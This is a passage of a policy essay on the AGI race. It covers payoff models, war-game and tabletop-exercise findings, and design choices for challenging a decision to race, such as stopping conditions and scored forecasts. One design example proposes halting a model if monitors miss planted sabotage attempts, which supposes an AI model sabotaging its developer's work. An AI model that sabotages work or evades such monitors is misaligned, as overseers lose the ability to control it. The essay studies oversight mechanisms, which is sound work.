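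If challengers convince both countries that the harm is 25, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and each gets 70. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do so, because it gets 45 that way and only 27 by holding back alone. Persuading only one government may therefore change nothing. Each government has to know that the other has also changed its mind and be able to check what the other is doing. In a version with repeated decisions, Abraham and colleagues find restraint easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Leaders who think it is months away have less reason to hold back, so challengers should also question their forecasts of when it will arrive.

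Some experimental evidence suggests that better estimates of risk would not be enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had done, and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The game was simplified, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies. But the pattern suggests that someone challenging a decision to race should ask what the leaders would do if they fell behind, because leaders who promise to be careful may be expecting to stay ahead.

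### AI strategy exercises

In one role-playing game about the AI race, *Intelligence Rising*, four teams represent two governments and two technology companies, usually from the United States and China. They compete to build AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep some of this secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll helps determine whether the final AI is safe.

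*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The companies almost always raced when their research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

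This is the most direct evidence available on the claim that "we would then stop", and it is discouraging. The players also knew something about AI, since in at least 25 of the games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Some teams did pause before reaching AGI, and those games often ended better. A stopping condition may be easier to keep if it applies well before AGI.

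The games also cast doubt on the claim that a lead gives its holder time. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, and teams stole research from each other in nearly every game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. When governments agreed to slow down, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret.

However, the designers built some of these results into the game. They set AI to advance quickly and let companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper, and who had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Teams also have victory conditions, and a team that waits on the last turn may have no later turn to benefit from.

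War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* illustrates how much a war game's instructions can matter. In two tests of a game with AI players, two nuclear-armed states found ways out of a border crisis. In a third, the organisers told one state to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The organisers admit that a few runs can't show which change in the design was responsible. But players in a game about the AI race may likewise take more risks if the rules reward them for winning it.

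RAND, the American research organisation, runs shorter exercises. Girven, who works on them, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios and says their purpose is preparation rather than prediction. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which participants advised the president. In the scenario, they learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support.

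The participants' recommendations depended on their beliefs about the rival. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. These are roughly the two beliefs in the race calculation, and the participants had no way to settle either. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* describes a separate set of 26 games on AI's economic effects. The players, who included former officials, found no easy way to choose between speed and stability.

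*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises held that year in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 serving senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. In the second turn, a competitor appeared with an equally capable model that was harder to control because it was openly available.

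The officials had to rely on the company's own account of the risk. They spent time debating whether they faced a crisis, and afterwards they wanted their own technical experts and thresholds agreed in advance. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong model. The scenario was about responding to misuse rather than deciding whether to race, but a government that funds a national champion would be similarly embarrassed if it had to stop that company.

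The organisers designed all these exercises to teach or prepare the players, so the results can't show whether a challenge mechanism would have changed the decisions. A better test would be fairly easy to run. In a randomly chosen half of the games, organisers could have every team write its stopping conditions on the first turn, or add a player who sincerely favours delay. Since no team in 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* delayed at the end, even a handful of delays would be worth noticing.

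### Would the devices work in an AI race?

Advocates of outside challenge can argue that AI is in several ways an easier case than war. A company can rerun a disputed test, which a general staff can't do with an invasion. The race also involves many decisions about training and release, so a warning that comes too late for one model may be in time for the next. RAND recommends that the US government build the capacity to evaluate frontier AI itself instead of relying on the companies' reports. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise want governments to form their own technically informed view. Most of the information outsiders lack is in the companies' files and computers, so access to them is unusually valuable.

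Critics such as Not For Private Gain suspect that voluntary checks will mostly be for show, and want binding rules. A company that heeds even a good warning may lose ground to one that ignores it. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* concluded that giving governments and AI developers more information would not be enough, and that changing their incentives was crucial. The race experiment led its researchers to a similar conclusion. A review that changes nothing may also give leaders the clear conscience that Thomson described.

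This is a strong case against relying on challenge alone, particularly to test the claim that a company would stop. But under a binding rule, someone still has to find out whether a model is dangerous and whether the developer has complied. Companies can satisfy a badly written law without becoming safer, and a national law doesn't bind a foreign rival. Outside review and a binding rule would be more useful together, provided the reviewers were competent and the rule gave their results consequences.

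Others think delay is itself dangerous. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. Delay also postpones the benefits, and Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could add $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world economy. On this view, an objector who holds up a sound project does damage, and reviews developed for wars of choice don't suit a race that a rival has already started.

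The argument depends heavily on a lasting first-mover advantage, and someone could test whether that advantage exists without pausing anything. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that expecting an overwhelming and enduring advantage could drive an all-out race that endangers the United States. It proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient. If a country could come second without disaster, v would be higher and racing would be worthwhile less often. The people who are surest of the advantage may also allow the least time to examine it. In RAND's exercise, participants who believed in the advantage favoured an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

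It is also uncertain how far the record of intelligence services and wars applies to AI, because nobody has yet controlled an AI more capable than people. Ridgway's staff could count ports and roads, and they knew what earlier armies had needed, but someone challenging an AI developer may have no more relevant experience than the developer. An experiment on today's models is therefore more valuable than an expert's opinion, although a good result may not hold for more capable models. The lack of experience also makes it risky to recruit all the challengers from the same small community as the developers, because they may share the developers' mistaken assumptions.

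### Design choices

Anyone who set up a challenge to a racing strategy would have to make at least five choices. The evidence for each is uneven.

| Choice | What it might involve | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the challengers | A body that does not run the race picks them, and includes people who sincerely doubt the plan | Team B's members were known pessimists; experiments favour authentic dissent | Moderate for sincere doubters, weak for who appoints |
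| Access | Staff, unpublished tests, schedules and intelligence about the rival | Israeli reviewers struggled to assess their own army; European officials depended on a company's word | Weak, from cases and exercises |
| Duty to reply in writing | The leader answers each main objection before acting, and an outsider judges the answers | Reasoning and a few cases | Weak |
| Stopping conditions fixed beforehand | A measurable result, a deadline and a named person who must act | OpenAI shelved a model after a bad test; Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | Mixed |
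| Scored forecasts | Short-range predictions about one's own side and the rival | Forecasting tournaments and Canadian intelligence records | Good for accuracy, untested for decisions to race |

The appointing body should look for two kinds of doubter. An engineer who thinks the safeguards will fail can test p, but she may know nothing about the Chinese or American government. Someone else has to question assumptions about what the rival wants and whether it would slow down. Companies have little reliable information about the rival, so governments may have to supply intelligence. The appointing body should not pick only people who agree about the rival.

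The duty to reply would have been useful to Shlomo Kashi. Israeli naval intelligence drafted an answer to him in 2003 but never sent it. If it had, he could have challenged its reasoning about Hezbollah's missiles. Under the same duty, an AI company might have to write down why it believes a two-month pause would let a rival win. No experiment has shown that such a rule improves decisions, and busy leaders may delegate the reply to a skilled writer.

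A stopping condition needs to be definite. For example, a company could agree that if its monitors miss more than 5 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, a named official must halt internal use of the model within a day. Any exception for a rival's progress should be just as definite. If the company may continue whenever its leaders feel that a rival is close, the condition will fail when the pressure to continue is greatest. Fixing the exception beforehand would at least make them specify how close a rival must be and what evidence they would accept.

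Staff could make scored forecasts about both safety and competition. They might predict how many planted attacks the monitors will catch next month, whether a rival will release a more capable model by 1 March, and how far the company would fall behind if it waited. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. If its leaders had written down beforehand what they expected to lose from each pause, they could compare those forecasts with what happened and would know a little more about whether the losses from another pause would be acceptable.
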